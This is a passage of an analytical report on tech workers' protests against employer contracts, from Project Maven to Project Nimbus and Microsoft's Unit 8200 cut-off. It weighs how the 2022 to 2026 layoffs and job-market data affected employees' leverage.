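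The organisers wanted Google to end the forced arbitration that kept complaints out of court. They also asked for equal pay and opportunity, a public report on sexual harassment, a better way to report misconduct, and an employee representative on the board. Google quickly dropped forced arbitration for sexual harassment and assault claims, then extended the change to all employment disputes in early 2019. Kowitt counts this as the only demand that Google met, although the company also revised its internal reporting channels. Some of the organisers later lobbied Congress for a wider ban. In 2022 Congress passed a law that lets people with sexual harassment claims go to court even if they have signed an arbitration agreement.

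A brief walkout clearly got results faster than months of letters had over Maven, though Google probably lost little work because of it. Pichai supported it in advance, and Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, joined in with her team. Most of the pressure must have come from embarrassment and from seeing how many people could organise in a week.

Of all the demands, the board seat would have most helped staff who objected to products, because it would have given them a regular voice in decisions before the company signed anything. Google refused it. Fong-Jones considered this the campaign's biggest disappointment and left the company a few months later.

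### Letters against work for the immigration agencies

In the summer of 2018, the US government was separating children from parents who had crossed the Mexican border illegally. Tech employees began looking at what their companies sold to the agencies involved, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Their letters came out within days of one another in June, shortly after Google's announcement about Maven.

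Microsoft staff asked the company to cancel a $19.4 million cloud contract with ICE. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, condemned the separation policy but kept the contract, telling employees it covered things like email, calendars and document management.

More than 650 people at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and staff, asked the company to reconsider its work for CBP. They made up roughly 2% of its workforce, while about 5% of Google's full-time staff had signed the Maven letter by June. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said that CBP was not using the software to separate families. Salesforce kept the contract and later set up an office to consider the ethical use of its products.

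In a 2018 letter, Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to cut ties with ICE and stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon did neither at the time. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it paused sales of facial recognition to police forces for a year, and it later extended the pause indefinitely. Employees had helped keep attention on the issue, but calling the pause their victory would overstate their role.

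These campaigns consisted mostly of letters, so they did the companies little direct harm. Refusing to do the work would also have been harder than at Google, where engineers were adapting AI tools for Maven and meeting military users to find out what they needed. Much of what the immigration agencies bought was standard software that the companies already sold to thousands of other customers. An engineer who maintains an email service cannot easily refuse to maintain it for one government agency.

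### Microsoft's headsets for the Army

In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. The headset lays digital images over the wearer's view, and the Army wanted it for training and combat. The following February, a group of employees published a letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract. They complained that engineers who had worked on HoloLens for architects and game players were now helping to build a weapon without having agreed to it.

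Nadella defended the contract within days, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected governments. The company had already told staff in October 2018 that anyone who objected to military projects could ask to work on something else. The offer was shrewd because it gave objectors a way to avoid the work while the projects continued.

Staff did not walk out or resign in large numbers, and the protest had no visible effect on the business. In March 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal with Microsoft worth up to about $22 billion over ten years. Microsoft handed control of the programme to the defence company Anduril in 2025, long after the protest had died down.

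### GitHub's contract with ICE

In October 2019, staff at GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code that Microsoft had owned for about a year, learned that their employer was renewing a software licence for ICE. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, told them that the licence had brought in less than $200,000. He said GitHub would give $500,000 to charities helping immigrants but would not drop ICE as a customer.

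More than a hundred employees signed a letter in response, and several resigned over the following weeks. GitHub still kept the contract.

This is hard to explain if the company was weighing the cost of resignations only against the revenue from one licence. Even at the slack-market figure of $200,000 per refusal, a single resignation would have cost as much as the sale was worth, and the promised donation was more than twice the value of the sale. Management must have thought more was at stake. It may have been worried about other government customers, including Microsoft's, or about encouraging staff to object to the next sale. Executives may accept a loss to keep control of such decisions, as Kalecki suspected of factory owners.

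### Amazon's climate campaign

Amazon's office staff did better with a campaign on climate change. In April 2019, more than 4,500 of them publicly asked the company to do more to reduce its emissions and stop providing special cloud services to oil and gas companies. They backed a shareholder resolution, which failed in May.

They then planned a walkout for 20 September, in which workers from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter joined. Tarnoff calls it the first industry-wide action by full-time tech office staff. The Amazon group had three demands:

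- zero emissions by 2030
- no custom cloud contracts for fossil fuel companies
- no money for politicians and lobbyists who denied climate change

The day before the walkout, Bezos promised that Amazon would reach net zero emissions by 2040 and announced an order for 100,000 electric delivery vans. Given the timing, the campaign likely had some influence, at least on when Amazon made the announcement. But the target was ten years later than the staff wanted. Amazon could also promise to clean up its own operations without giving up any customers, and Bezos refused to stop serving oil and gas companies.

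The pledge remained in place after the protest, but Amazon's reported emissions rose in each of the next two years as the business grew. The result was a partial win for staff, as Amazon mainly conceded the demand that did not require it to give up sales.

### Firings before the layoffs

Companies took a harder line with the people who organised these campaigns even before the mass layoffs. In April 2019, two leaders of the Google walkout, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused the company of retaliating against them. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) details the claims in their open letter.

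Earlier that month, Google had disbanded an advisory council on AI after staff objected to one of its members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Whittaker, who had worked on AI ethics for years, said managers then told her she could stay only if she gave up that work, including her role at an outside institute she had co-founded. Stapleton, a marketing manager who had been at Google for almost 12 years, said that two months after the walkout her manager told her she would lose half the people who reported to her. She said Google reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

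Google denied retaliating and said it often gave people new assignments. Employees held a sit-in on 1 May to support the two women, but both left the company that summer.

In November 2019, Google fired four employees involved in organising, and in December it fired a fifth. It accused the four of breaking its data security rules, while they said it was punishing them for activism. Some of them had campaigned against work for the immigration agencies. In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally firing two of the five. Google denied the accusation. The company had also begun to limit access to internal information and had cut back the all-hands meetings that Maven's opponents had used effectively.

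Amazon fired two leaders of its climate campaign, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, in April 2020, after they spoke up for warehouse workers during the pandemic. The company said they had repeatedly broken its policies. Tim Bray, a vice-president and well-known engineer, resigned in protest and estimated that leaving would cost him more than a million dollars. Amazon settled with Cunningham and Costa in 2021 but did not rehire them.

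The most famous departure was Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. In late 2020, managers told her either to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, or to remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru replied with a list of conditions and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

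More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure. Pichai apologised that her departure had made some staff doubt their place at the company, and promised a review. Google did not reinstate Gebru, and in February 2021 it fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company.

Gebru had a rare combination of skills and an international reputation, so she should have been hard to replace. But being hard to replace protects an employee only if the company wants somebody to keep doing the same job. Managers who saw her criticism as a problem may have considered her departure a gain, even if it damaged Google's reputation with other researchers. Her conditional offer to leave gave them an opportunity to let her go.

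| Case | What staff did | What the company decided | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Letter, about a dozen resignations, refusal of related work | Google did not renew | Another firm took over, partly on Google's servers |
| JEDI at Google, 2018 | Maven protest, refusal to build the air gap | Google did not bid | Google shared the replacement contract in 2022 |
| JEDI at Microsoft, 2018 | Letter | Microsoft bid and won | The Pentagon scrapped JEDI in 2021 |
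| Dragonfly, 2018 | Letter, resignations, strike fund | Google ended the project | Google confirmed the end in 2019 |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Stoppage by about 20,000 people | Google ended forced arbitration but refused a board seat | Congress passed a related law in 2022 |
| Immigration agencies, 2018 | Letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce | All three kept the business | Amazon paused police sales of facial recognition in 2020 |
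| Army HoloLens, 2019 | Letter | Microsoft kept the contract | The Army agreed to a far larger deal in 2021 |
| GitHub and ICE, 2019 | Letter, several resignations | GitHub renewed the licence | GitHub kept the contract despite the resignations |
| Amazon and climate, 2019 | Letter, walkout | Amazon set a 2040 target but kept its oil and gas customers | Amazon fired two leaders in 2020 |
| Gebru's departure, 2020 | Letter from more than 2,000 employees | Google did not reinstate her | Google fired her co-lead in 2021 |

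## How far did the layoffs turn a shortage of workers into a surplus?

The protests of 2018 to 2021 took place while tech companies were struggling to hire, and the shortage got worse before it ended. In June 2022, unemployment in American tech occupations was below 2%, according to the IT trade association CompTIA (2022). Employers were advertising more than twice as many software jobs as before the pandemic. The number of advertisements then fell until early 2025, and large companies that had rarely laid people off began to do it routinely.

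### What the layoff totals count

The most widely quoted totals come from Layoffs.fyi, a website that collects reports of job cuts at tech companies worldwide. It counted about 165,000 cuts in 2022 and about 260,000 in 2023, the worst year so far. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) gives the site's totals as 152,922 for 2024 and 122,549 for 2025. The 2026 count had reached 123,305 by early September, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026).

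Doctorow's figure of more than 400,000 jobs in two years (260,000 in 2023 and 160,000 in 2024) is close to these. A May 2025 Washington Post article, which the Daily Herald ran as *Big Tech takes a harder line against worker activism, political dissent*, cited Layoffs.fyi for more than half a million cuts since 2023. That total is harder to match. The yearly figures for 2023 and 2024 add up to only about 413,000, so most of 2025's cuts would have had to come before the middle of May. If the count starts in 2022, the total easily passes half a million.

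Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, puts the number of workers laid off since the start of 2025 at close to 400,000, including over 150,000 in 2026. Layoffs.fyi had counted only about 246,000 by September 2026. The larger figure probably comes from adding 150,000 to a count of roughly 245,000 for 2025 alone, which gives 395,000. That 2025 count is by the company RationalFX and is reported in TechNode Global (2026).

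The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts only job cuts that employers announce in the United States. Its total for tech in 2025 was about 154,000 (Fortune, 2026), higher than Layoffs.fyi's worldwide total. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the figure at 178,450 for the first eleven months of 2026, up 16% from the same period of 2025 and more than in any other industry. Announced cuts can take a long time to happen, and many affect recruiters or sales staff rather than engineers.

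These counts leave out hiring. CompTIA's *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI* (2026) estimates that net tech employment fell by 0.3% in 2025, or about 29,000 jobs out of 9.6 million. That is less than a fifth of the cuts Challenger counted, so most of the people who lost their jobs, or others like them, must have found work.

Official payroll figures look worse. *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015* (Kumar, 2026) reports 2.74 million jobs in September 2026, down 120,000 in a year. That figure appears to cover the government's "information" sector, which includes film studios, publishers and phone companies but leaves out programmers who work for banks or hospitals. In December 2026, CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) reported that tech employment was growing at those other employers. Both reports can be right if tech jobs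 are moving out of tech companies. In that case, an engineer who leaves Google over a contract can still find work, but more likely at an insurer than at a rival that would match the pay.

### Vacancies, unemployment and job searches

Job advertisements better show how easily someone who quits could find another job. The job site Indeed publishes an index of American software postings, set to 100 in February 2020. The index stood at 66 in early February 2025, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) from FRED, a public database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. By June 2026 it had recovered to about 72.5. Postings for all jobs were by then back at their February 2020 level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, so software postings had recovered much less than postings overall. The index covers only one website,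 and a single advertisement can represent several jobs or a job the employer doesn't seriously intend to fill.

Unemployment rose too, though less than one might expect from the layoffs. The table gives the rates as first reported. CompTIA calculates the tech rate from the government's monthly household survey. The later figures come from coverage of CompTIA's releases in CIO Dive, HRTech Cube and the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (2026).

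| Month | Tech occupations | All US workers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| October 2024 | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| November 2025 | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| January 2026 | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| July 2026 | 2.8% | 4.3% |

In all five months, tech workers were less likely to be unemployed than other Americans. Single months are unreliable, as CompTIA warns, and the tech unemployment rate had briefly reached 3.7% in June 2024. But overall, the market loosened until late 2025 and then tightened again.

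The tech unemployment rate also leaves out some of the people who have had the hardest time. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1% in 2023, about three times the rate for tech occupations that October. The survey also counts engineers who take much worse jobs as employed and leaves out foreign engineers who have gone home.

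Official figures don't show how often programmers quit or how long they take to find work. Across all industries, the share of American workers quitting each month fell from about 3% in early 2022 to about 2% in 2025, which suggests that workers in general had become warier of leaving their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that 28% of unemployed Americans in November 2026 had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. This figure overstates how long a typical search takes, because people who find work quickly soon drop out of the count. Still, it makes the seven-month search in the earlier invented example look long but not rare.

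### Why companies cut jobs

Over-hiring during the pandemic best explains how the downturn began. Meta nearly doubled its staff between the end of 2019 and September 2022, to about 87,000, because it expected the surge in online activity to last. It laid off 11,000 people that November. CIO Dive reports that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, blames such overstaffing for part of the weak hiring since. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* compares tech with banking and finance, which had the second-largest pandemic hiring boom, and shows that tech hired more frantically and then cut back harder.

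At about the same time, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023. Higher rates hurt companies whose profits lie years ahead, especially startups that depend on investors' money. Those startups are among the places an unhappy engineer at a big company might go. The effect of higher rates is hard to separate from that of over-hiring, since both would have led to cuts in late 2022. But rates can't be the full explanation, because the Federal Reserve began lowering them in September 2024 and software postings were still about a third below their pre-pandemic level in February 2025.

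Another explanation is that executives copied Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees within days. Musk said that only about 1,500 remained by the following April. The site had outages but kept running. Marc Benioff of Salesforce said in 2023 that every chief executive in Silicon Valley had looked at what Musk did and wondered whether to do something similar.

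Software postings had been falling since the spring, so Twitter's layoffs can't have started the downturn, but they may have made deep cuts more respectable. They also gave managers a reason to think they had overestimated how much they would lose when engineers left. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, managers may have lowered their estimate of r even where the real cost of replacing someone had not changed.

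More recently, companies have blamed AI for layoffs. *Tech Layoffs 2026*, by the Indian news agency IANS (2026), reports a count by the website TradingPlatforms in which AI was a stated factor in 91,215 of 163,427 tech layoffs in 2026, or 56%. This is much weaker evidence of automation than it seems, because such data record what people attributed to AI without confirming that it replaced anybody, as EconoTimes points out in *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026). Companies also have a reason to cite AI, since shares in Cisco and ServiceNow rose sharply after the two companies announced AI-focused restructuring.

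Companies cut many of these jobs to pay for AI, not because AI could do them. Meta laid off 8,000 people in 2026 to offset its spending on AI, and was considering moving another 7,000 into AI roles, according to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026). If a company fires engineers to buy chips, someone still has to maintain what they built, and the remaining staff may be as hard to replace as before, or harder. Workers lose leverage when a coding tool can do their work, because the company then has less need of an engineer who refuses a project on ethical grounds.

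The available evidence mostly counts against the idea that AI tools are simply replacing programmers. Vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) similarly argues that official payroll data don't fit the idea that ChatGPT caused the information sector's job losses. In February 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits programs largely on its own. Over the next sixteen months or so, software job postings rose by almost 15% while postings overall fell by 7%.

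Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing a coincidence "that cannot be ignored", but it also admits that other things were changing, including tax law. In July 2025 Congress again let companies deduct the cost of American software development immediately, after three years of making them spread the deduction over five years. Coding tools have kept improving since June 2026, when these data end, so the rebound is limited evidence of what happens once the tools can do most of a senior engineer's job.

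### For whom is there a surplus?

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. This could be because experienced programmers are using AI for tasks that companies used to give to beginners, or because employers with plenty of applicants have become choosier. Either way, the recovery has helped junior engineers much less than the overall index suggests.

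Demand also varied by speciality. Indeed Hiring Lab found that at the end of 2025, tech postings that mentioned AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while tech postings as a whole were 34% below theirs. Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026) reports that postings in IT and in data and analytics were still falling by more than 10% a year in January 2026. Pay for software developers was growing at 2.1% a year, the same rate as for everyone else. A real surplus of developers would probably have slowed their pay growth more.

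Engineers on work visas face a much harsher market than colleagues with the same skills. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Conditions also differ by country. Information Age's *Australian tech job ads hit new historic low* (2026) suggests Australia had no recovery like the American one.

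A literal surplus would mean more people looking for tech jobs than jobs on offer. CompTIA's figures put about 6.6 million Americans in tech occupations, so the 4% unemployment rate of November 2025 meant roughly 275,000 people were out of work, while employers were advertising 436,000 tech jobs. By July 2026 about 190,000 were unemployed and 603,000 jobs were advertised, more than three per person. This comparison understates the competition for jobs, because graduates and people who already have jobs apply too. But even with twice as many job seekers in July, there would still have been more advertised jobs than people looking.

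So "surplus" seems right for new graduates, and probably for many junior staff, but too strong for experienced engineers. Their market went from an extreme shortage to fairly ordinary, and they can usually find work but can no longer expect a better job the same day. Demand has also been picking up. CompTIA (2026) reported that in September employers wanted more tech staff than at any time in three years. If Doctorow is right about where staff got their power, senior people, at least, should be starting to regain some of it.

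### Why staff are still afraid

Employees don't sound as if their position is recovering. Dan Freedman, an engineer at Google for 14 years and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that his colleagues used to have several other jobs they could move to, but no longer do. "Everything feels so much more fragile," Freedman said. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' organising at Columbia University, blames both the repeated layoffs and AI companies' promises to automate programming, which she thinks have given employers permission to cut jobs.

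The weaker job market seems to have made tech workers quieter about ethics. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, its internal message boards were remarkably quiet, people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post. One employee asked, "Where is the petition?" Timnit Gebru, who still hears from Google staff, thought they were depressed and scared. But Google had fired more than 50 people over a protest the year before, so the job market can't be the only reason for the silence.

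Reporters tend to interview organisers and critics, who may be more worried than their colleagues. But similar worries appear in reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. Fortune (2025) reports that mentions of layoffs and job insecurity were more common in late 2025 than in March 2020, when the pandemic began, though this covers every industry, not only tech.

Fear of layoffs can be reasonable even when fewer than 3% of tech workers are unemployed, because an engineer who soon finds another job may still lose pay and unvested stock. Repeated layoffs also make it riskier to annoy a manager, even for someone who never intends to quit. A company already cutting 10% of its staff can include a troublesome employee without giving that as the reason.

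Fear has pushed some people toward organising instead. Freedman said that conversations about organising at Google had doubled in a year. The union is now asking for job security, including protection for colleagues on visas, before it makes what Freedman called "more powerful demands".

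## How have companies treated objecting staff since the layoffs began?

Some of the hardest disputes between tech companies and their staff since late 2022 have been over cloud computing for Israel. The most contested contract is Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion deal that Google and Amazon won in 2021, before the layoffs, when companies were still struggling to hire. The deal was to build data centres in Israel and supply its government, including the military, with cloud services and AI tools. Staff opposition grew after October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and Israel went to war in Gaza.

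### A contract designed to withstand protest

When Israeli officials announced the deal in May 2021, they said it would keep services running even if campaigners pushed the suppliers to boycott the country, according to The Times of Israel. Zviel Ganz, a Finance Ministry lawyer, told reporters that the tender did not allow the companies to shut the services down or refuse to serve particular government bodies, Data Center Dynamics reported. Earlier that month, after Google had won the tender, more than 250 of its employees had asked executives to end contracts with institutions, including the army, that supported violations of Palestinian rights.

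In December 2020 a company lawyer warned Google's executives that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes two later internal reports, in which Google was expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service and no right to restrict what the Ministry of Defense moved onto it. A consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal recommended keeping AI tools from the military. KQED reports that the contract runs for seven years, but according to one of the internal reports, Israel could extend it up to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

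Google says publicly that the Israeli ministries have agreed to its terms of service, and Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, told employees much the same in October 2024. But according to an Israeli government document that The Intercept reviewed, only "adjusted" terms apply. The Finance Ministry keeps those terms confidential, so staff can't check what Google is able to forbid.

More details leaked in October 2025. The Guardian reported that the companies could not suspend Israel's access even if it broke their terms of use, and The Jerusalem Post reported that a supplier that withdrew on its own would face heavy sanctions. The Finance Ministry rejected as baseless the claim that its suppliers were breaking the law. Google and Amazon also denied legal wrongdoing, according to Android Authority.

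These terms make it much harder for staff to win. Google's Maven contract lasted 18 months, so management could satisfy critics by letting it expire. To leave Nimbus early, Google would probably have to break a contract with a government. It would also give up expected revenue. One internal report estimated that the Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from the military, banks and private companies. If the project were worth that much to Google, stopping it would take 4,715 refusals at the invented tight-market cost of $700,000 each, or 16,500 at the slack-market cost of $200,000. Revenue overstates the project's worth, since Google also has to pay for the data centre, but the calculation leaves out any penalty for withdrawing. Even in a boom, stopping Nimbus might have required nearly everyone who signed the Maven letter to refuse to work.

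Google could still withdraw if it were willing to pay for breaking the contract, but the terms rule out easier concessions, such as dropping one military agency or switching off one AI tool. Staff could have had more influence before Google signed, but few of them would have known about the bid then.

### Google's firings in April 2024

Google's treatment of people who opposed Nimbus had caused complaints even before the layoffs. Ariel Koren, an employee who campaigned against the contract, left in August 2022 and accused the company of retaliating against her and others who had spoken up for Palestinians. In March 2024, Google fired a cloud engineer who had interrupted a speech by the head of its Israeli business.

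On 16 April 2024, a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid organised sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Dozens of employees took part, some of them in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. After nearly ten hours, police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google fired 28 employees the next day.

Chris Rackow, Google's head of security, explained the firings in a memo that Quartz published, writing that protesters had taken over office space, defaced property, physically obstructed colleagues' work and made them feel threatened. He wrote that anyone who thought Google would overlook such conduct should "think again". The following week Google fired more people, saying it had needed time to identify protesters who wore masks and no badges. The campaign put the total at more than 50, according to Los Angeles Times' *Google fired at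 least 20 additional workers after last week’s Gaza protest* (2024), and said that some of those fired had only been near the protest. Google insisted it had confirmed that each person had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity".

Google could have afforded these firings in 2018 too. Replacing 50 people would have cost $35 million at the invented tight-market rate, or $10 million at the slack-market rate, and both are small beside $3.3 billion. The greater danger in 2018 would have been how other employees reacted. Google fired five organisers in late 2019, during the boom. In 2024 it fired about ten times as many within a week, and nothing like the 20,000-person walkout followed.

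The job market probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Sundar Pichai had approved the 2018 walkout in advance, and employees largely agreed about sexual harassment but were deeply divided over Gaza. Many employers would also fire people for occupying an executive's office in any job market.

Hasan Ibraheem, one of the fired employees, told reporters that Google paid its staff enough "to not think too much about what they are doing". Ibraheem said the pay had not been worth it. This fits Shapiro and Stiglitz's account of high pay as a way to discipline workers, but some people will clearly give up the pay anyway.

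### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had made a concession on a similar issue in 2020, when it sold its stake in an Israeli facial recognition company after thousands of employees and activists protested. They suspected the company of helping to monitor Palestinians. In 2024, a group of employees started No Azure for Apartheid, named after Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to demand that Microsoft stop working for the Israeli military.

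Hossam Nasr, an engineer who had worked on Azure, helped start the group. In October 2024 he organised a lunchtime vigil at Microsoft's Redmond headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. He told In These Times (*AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*) that Microsoft fired him by phone the next day. Fortune (2025) reports that the company fired two people over the vigil, which it had not authorised, and said only that it had followed "internal policy".

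In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of AI models through Azure had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack. The campaign continued that month, and Microsoft removed at least five employees wearing protest T-shirts from a staff meeting. In April, it fired two other employees who had shouted during an event with Bill Gates and Satya Nadella, the chief executive.

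In May, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a review that it said was a response to employee and public concerns about these media reports. It had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But it admitted it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft ordered a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling.

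Protesters set up camp at the Redmond headquarters the following week, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft reviewing Israeli military's use of its tech amid worker protests*. Former employees and local activists joined them. Later in August, some protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and the company fired four employees over the protests. By late September, about a dozen Microsoft employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest, according to The New Arab.

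In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Investigators had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including records of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

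### Who deserves the credit?

Microsoft's decision to cut off services is the most important concession objecting staff can point to since the layoffs began, so it matters how much they contributed to it. They had campaigned for most of a year before the Guardian's report and won a review, which cleared the company. Microsoft cut off the services within 50 days of the Guardian publishing specific allegations. The camp at headquarters can't have caused the second review, which Microsoft had already announced, but it may have made it more awkward for that review to clear the company too.

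Smith gave the press much of the credit and thanked the Guardian for its reporting. He said some of the newspaper's sources were outside Microsoft and knew things the company could not learn without breaking its promise not to look at customers' data. Investigators used only Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. Once investigators knew where to look, those records were enough to show that something was wrong.

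Staff probably mattered in two ways. Microsoft named their concerns as one reason for the first review, and by the summer the protests had made the subject hard to ignore. Insiders may also have given reporters evidence, since the Associated Press used internal company data and documents for its February investigation. Leaking doesn't require a strong job market, because even an employee who is easy to replace can do it with access to the right files and a good chance of not being caught.

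Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that it feared losing engineers. The decision also meant giving up fairly little business, since Microsoft cut off particular services to one unit and kept the rest of its business with the ministry, including work on cybersecurity.

Google and Amazon also faced staff campaigns and damaging press reports, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained in *Google and Amazon* (April 2026) that neither had acted over Nimbus. Their contract probably explains much of the difference from Microsoft. According to the Jerusalem Post, Microsoft could easily end its service to the military because the deal was a standard commercial one and the disputed data was on servers outside Israel. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, but reportedly lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to Engadget's *Google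 and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*. Refusing those terms left it able to agree to its staff's demands later.

The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. In November 2026, Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* reported on documents showing that the Israeli army had put 3.5 million photographs on Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition. The documents cover photographs, not phone calls, so they don't prove that the unit carried out its plan, but they show that the army had another supplier for this kind of work.

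Microsoft also changed some of its procedures. In November 2025 it opened an internal channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns about how customers use its products. Reports can be anonymous, and the company's ban on retaliation applies, according to Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously*. But the channel is mainly for reporting possible breaches of Microsoft's policies, so it is less useful to someone who thinks a policy is wrong. After Covington finished its investigation, Microsoft also promised stricter checks before signing deals with security agencies, as The Decoder reports. Early checks are valuable because a company can turn down a contract much more easily than leave one. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) shows that the organisers were still demanding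 a complete break with the Israeli military in August 2026.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had advised researchers in 2019 to vote with their feet. He and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, defended the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together.

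While the pledge was in place, staff could argue that a contract broke Google's own rules without having to persuade executives that it was immoral. At the October 2024 meeting, Walker had to answer a question about how Nimbus fitted the principles. That question lost most of its force when Google dropped the pledge four months later. In 2025 the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, still cited the weakened principles as one reason shareholders should reject an independent audit of how customers used its technology for surveillance and war, according to The Intercept.

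Fear of losing their jobs may explain why employees reacted so quietly, but so could seven years of staff turnover or a belief that petitions no longer worked.

### Less room to argue at work

Google and other companies have also made it harder for objectors to use internal posts and staff meetings to find one another. Pichai told staff after the 2024 sit-ins that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google, Twitter and Meta, told the Washington Post that companies had strongly discouraged or banned the open political discussion that was normal a decade ago.

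*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how Google treated Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London. In 2025, she asked to discuss the Nimbus contract at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. Liguori then began posting news articles about the contract in internal channels. She says Google deleted links that contained the word "genocide" because it counted as aggressive language. She resigned in October 2026.

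Liguori had signed a non-disparagement clause, which barred her from criticising Google for life. She told Breese that she had been ready to lose her job, but that the risk of Google suing her was different. In November 2026, after she had spoken out anyway, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Meta, by contrast, used such an agreement in March 2025 to get an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticising the company.

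Some staff now take more care to protect themselves. In late 2025, about 1,200 Amazon employees signed an open letter that criticised the company's layoffs and accused it of disregarding its climate goals. Amazon replied that it was still making progress towards those goals. The signatories gave their job titles instead of their names, according to The New York Times' *Despite Crackdown on Activism, Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights* (2025). More than 4,500 employees had publicly backed the climate campaign of 2019. Fear hasn't stopped the group behind the letter from recruiting, as more than half of the signatories had not been involved with it before that October.

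### The 2026 letter on immigration enforcement

In a letter in early 2026, 900 Google employees called on the company to disclose its ties to the American government because they feared its technology was helping to make immigration enforcement harsher. The 2018 letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce were also about immigration enforcement. Ferra.ru's *Выступление главы Google прервали акцией протеста из-за контракта с Израилем* (2026), a report on students who walked out of a speech by Pichai, mentions the Google letter.

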